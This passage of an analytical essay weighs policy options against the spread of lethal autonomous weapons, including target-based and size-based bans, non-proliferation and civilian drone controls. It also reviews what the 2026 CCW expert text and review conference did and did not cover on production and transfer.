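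| Ban on small antipersonnel weapons | Ends gifts of small weapons | Leaves only larger weapons to steal | Makes small weapons a crime, but parts stay on sale | Programs for larger weapons can leak |
| Non-proliferation | Ends them, if every supplier joins | Stocks remain, and armies must guard them | Little effect | Military programs can leak |
| Controls on civilian drones | No effect | No effect | Makes large numbers harder to build | No effect |

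### Why "offensive" is hard to define

A full ban would do the most to cut off supplies from states, provided it covered making, storing and transferring the weapons as well as using them. Armies would also have less reason to pay for programs that choose targets, although they could still develop target recognition to help human pilots.

It is hard to decide what a ban on offensive autonomous weapons covers, because an army can use the same weapon to attack and to defend. A machine that shoots down drones can protect people in a city or an invading army's advancing tanks. "Offensive" could refer to the purpose for which a company designed the weapon, but the company can describe that purpose as it likes. It could also refer to what a commander is trying to do on a given day, but then nobody could know when the weapon was made whether it was legal.

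CCW delegates ran into a similar problem. On 4 September 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired their expert group, recorded that the group's definition depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, delegates had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's design purpose or primary function. A definition based on capability stops a manufacturer from escaping it by calling its product defensive. But it also covers a naval gun that picks out and destroys missiles on its own, so a ban on everything within the definition would include systems that Russell wants to leave alone. An earlier draft from the group left room for states to exclude certain types later.

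The ICRC instead proposed a rule based on the target. In August 2026 it asked states to ban the development and use of autonomous weapons that respond to the presence, proximity or contact of people, or whose target profile represents people. Armies could use other autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. They could not use one against a civilian bus that was carrying soldiers, because the bus might have returned to civilian use by the time the weapon struck it.

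A ban on autonomous weapons that target people fits the Kalashnikov argument better than a ban on "offensive" ones. Assassination, the repression of crowds and ethnic killing all require a weapon that targets people, and an engineer can say what a program is designed to target. But armies would still own large numbers of autonomous weapons that target vehicles. An armed group that captured some could use them against cars, or try to retrain the software to find people.

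### A size limit modelled on 1868

In late 2019 Max Tegmark invited a small group, including advocates and opponents of autonomous weapons, to his house in Boston to look for a compromise. Some were AI researchers, and others had military, diplomatic or arms control backgrounds. Russell, who was there, described the meeting in Issues in Science and Technology. The group seemed to make no progress for a while, but then began to consider a limited ban that would set a minimum weight and a minimum explosive payload, so that states could build large autonomous weapons but not small ones for killing people.

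Russell pointed to the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 as a precedent. After an engineer in Russia developed a musket ball that burst inside its victim, Russian diplomats worried that it would start an arms race. They convened a meeting where states agreed to ban exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams, but armies could keep their artillery shells. Russell thinks the ban has held, "at least approximately". However, the declaration's text covers only the use of such projectiles, and only in wars between the states that accepted it.

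A minimum size would address the danger that worries Russell most, very large numbers of weapons. His shipping container holds a million because he imagines each weapon as a few centimetres across. In 2022 Russell wrote that a fully autonomous quadcopter still had to be about 50 centimetres wide to carry its computer and power supply, and that special-purpose chips could make it smaller. If each of these 50-centimetre drones took up 20 centimetres of height, a forty-foot container would hold about 1,300 of them. A minimum size would make a massacre on the scale Russell fears much harder to supply and transport, even if the weapons were cheap.

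The major powers would also give up little. They could keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, so they would have less reason to fear a surprise from a rival. That makes them more likely to agree to this rule than to a full ban.

Whether the limit would help against armed groups depends on the number chosen. Russell's imagined quadcopter needs three grams of explosive. The Turkish Kargu drone carries a 1.1-kilogram warhead, and Russell, citing the UN, says non-state actors in Libya received Kargus. A 400-gram minimum for the explosive would ban the imagined quadcopter but allow the Kargu, which armed groups may already have had. Raising the minimum enough to ban the Kargu would also ban many of the small drones that armies now want to make autonomous.

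Inspectors could weigh a drone, but they would still have to tell small autonomous drones from small piloted ones, unless states banned both.

Russell called such an agreement "better than nothing", but worried that it would lead people to accept the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, whereas a total ban would keep the moral stigma. He expected manufacturers to keep pushing against the limit as they competed to make cheaper and more agile weapons, and he expected a black market to emerge. He thought the bans on chemical and biological weapons work partly because they are morally simple, and noted that the chemical ban prohibits irritant gases in war even though police in many countries may use them.

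Russell's own precedent counts somewhat against his claim that a size limit would produce more of a black market than a full ban. The 1868 declaration was a partial ban based on a weight limit, not a universal principle about explosives, and by his account it has roughly held for a century and a half. But exploding musket balls probably gave armies little advantage over ordinary ones. Small autonomous drones could give them a large advantage, so the pressure to break a size limit would be stronger. Russell did not explain why a size limit would lead to a larger black market, but one possible reason is that the factories and engineers making larger weapons legally would know how to make the smaller ones.

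### Letting the major powers keep the weapons

Robert Trager, in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a response to Russell's essay, suggested non-proliferation instead of an outright ban. He argued that major powers don't agree to give up militarily important technologies that they can't replace, but they might agree to keep autonomous weapons from spreading, especially the advanced and effective versions. He doesn't present this as ideal or simple. The major powers would have to give it a lot of attention and offer security guarantees to countries that gave up a means of defence. He thinks it might fail but could be worth trying.

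The proposal follows closely from the history of the Kalashnikov, which spread mainly because the Soviet Union chose to share it. It also requires less of the American and British officials who disliked Russell's talk in 2015, since they could keep their advantage. In the invented leakage example, armed groups got 42 per cent fewer weapons when sponsors mostly refused to supply them, even though states produced no fewer.

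However, an arms race among the major powers could continue. They would keep paying for better targeting software, which spies could steal or contractors could leak. A dictator whose state was allowed to own the weapons could still use them on his own people, and the signatories of the 2015 letter feared dictators as well as warlords.

It is also late to limit ownership to a few states. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reviewed at least 24 models of loitering munition in 2024, and the specifications of at least 14 suggest that they can follow or attack individual people autonomously. Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates matter more than some major powers as possible suppliers to armed groups, so an agreement that left out those three countries would miss much of the problem.

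Security guarantees may not be enough to persuade the other countries either. Poland, Finland and the Baltic states left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, even though their NATO allies have promised to defend them. Autonomous drones are likely to be more useful than mines, so a government in their position would want a very firm promise before it agreed to give them up while others kept them.

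### Controls on civilian drones

Bans and non-proliferation agreements restrict what states may make or hand over. Russell's 2022 article for the World Economic Forum dealt with groups that build their own weapons. He thought nobody could prevent targeting code from spreading, so the only plausible countermeasure was to control the drones themselves. He wanted manufacturers to follow know-your-customer rules, which require sellers to check who is buying and why, and to equip their drones with a hardware kill switch and geofencing, software that keeps a drone out of certain areas. Intelligence agencies would watch for anyone accumulating parts in bulk or building an assembly line.

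Russell did not expect this to stop small numbers of home-made weapons. He thought civilian deaths in a single atrocity might rise from tens to hundreds, whether or not the drones had pilots, and that assassins would be harder to trace. The controls were meant to prevent swarms. He compared them to the American rules on how much uranium a person may buy or possess, and to the checks that keep industrial chemicals out of weapons.

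Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider it inevitable that autonomous weapons will become available worldwide, and they call restrictions on AI hardware and software "futile". They also think such restrictions would do harm, because governments with an advantage would censor research and limit international collaboration. They would rather see governments regulate explicit weapons research and military datasets, and leave general-purpose hardware and AI models alone.

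Russell wanted to restrict aircraft, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues objected to restrictions on AI chips and programs, so their positions conflict less than they seem to. Their objection still applies to the geofencing in his plan, which is software that a group could remove if it were able to install its own flight program.

The trade in parts is a bigger obstacle. Far more people have a reason to buy small electric motors than uranium. A swarm of 10,000 quadcopters would need 40,000 motors, about one for every 700 that Russia and Ukraine probably used in 2025. An order of that size would stand out in northern Mali, but a front company could hide it in a country full of drone workshops. Controls on finished drones would also do little about groups that build their own from parts. These controls would work best against unskilled groups that need thousands of ready-made aircraft, and they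 would need the cooperation of China, where the largest manufacturer is based.

None of the bans solves the problem that armed groups could turn leaked piloted drones into autonomous weapons by changing the software. One of Russell's suggestions would help. He wanted arms makers to build piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit. Engineers could still alter the drones, but they would have to work on each one separately, whereas they can copy a program to thousands at once.

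Russell proposed these controls as an addition to a treaty. He wrote that they would be "pointless" if armed groups could get autonomous weapons directly from a manufacturer.

### What the September 2026 text covers

To slow the spread of autonomous weapons, a rule for states has to cover making or transferring them. A rule that covered only their use would do little. The laws of war allow soldiers to use Kalashnikovs and govern how they use them, but those laws did nothing to stop the Soviet Union from giving the rifles away.

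The CCW experts' draft of December 2025 did restrict supply, but only of autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with the laws of war. States were to "refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" these weapons, though they could keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. A drone that reliably finds and kills soldiers in an empty desert might be lawful, and this provision would then not stop a state from making a million of them and selling them to anyone.

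Even this was dropped on 3 September 2026, when in den Bosch circulated a revised draft without the former paragraph 34. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations could not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He added that the matter could return in future negotiations. Austria regretted losing a paragraph that "contained manufacturing and other issues", and Brazil and Belgium also regretted the deletion. Austria's remark and the order of the paragraphs in earlier drafts indicate that the deleted paragraph was the provision on manufacturing, stockpiling and transfer. Armenia said it would have liked the text to deal with transfers and with diversion, in which weapons end up with someone other than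 the intended recipient.

The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and that the final version does not mention design and development. The final version also narrowed the scope from all international law to the laws of war. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and adds that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement over the weapons.

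The remaining elements are a definition, a requirement for human control and judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) summarised this as agreement on the basic elements for defining autonomous weapons "and their use". The elements therefore seem to govern how armies use autonomous weapons, with little or nothing on who may make or sell them.

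Before the report was adopted, Turkey, whose state-linked manufacturer makes the Kargu, said that nothing in it should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity, or require states to share source code or training data. If other governments read it the same way, the report would not help inspectors tell autonomous drones from piloted ones.

The text still has some value for the argument. All 128 members of the CCW, including the United States, Russia, China and India, now share a definition, which any later rule on production or transfer will need. The human control requirement might also make armies less interested in weapons that they could only release in huge numbers and leave unsupervised. The December draft would have had states limit the number of attacks an autonomous weapon could carry out by itself. But limits on how armies use these weapons would not restrain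 a group that steals them.

### What states decided in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The delegates finished after 4 a.m. on 21 November.

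States gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, so states have not decided whether it will bind them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that members settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". Nearly 100 states had wanted binding rules, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the way to a binding instrument was "still open", according to A News. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

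Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the laws of war and which they can only regulate. Those laws deal mainly with how people fight. A government could agree that an autonomous weapon is lawful and still think it too dangerous to mass-produce because of who might later get hold of it. Unless delegates restore and widen the deleted provision, they will have no obvious place to discuss that risk.

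At the preparatory meeting in September, the main producers gave little sign of wanting to ban production. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the American delegate wanted further work on how existing law applies to the use of autonomous weapons. Russia saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions. India said that governments should avoid stigmatising emerging technologies, whereas Walsh hopes a treaty will stigmatise these weapons. China welcomed the report, but Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) had listed China among 40 countries calling for new law, with the note "on use only". China could accept a ban on use and go on making the weapons for export.

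Supporters of a stronger rule could leave the CCW, where one state can block a decision. Russell expected the issue to move to the UN General Assembly, which adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after a body that required consensus had failed to agree on it. In October 2026, 163 states in one of the Assembly's committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. A group of willing states could also write its own treaty, as happened with landmines, and cover production and transfer from the start. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the discussion between forums.

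A treaty without the main producers would not stop their production, so it would have to influence them through stigma. It would also leave out some of the governments likely to supply weapons to warring parties. Researchers have linked five governments, including Egypt, Russia and Turkey, to drone supplies for the two sides in Sudan. Egypt was on the 2021 list of countries calling for new law, but Russia opposes binding rules, and Turkey told the experts that their work should not become a step towards them.
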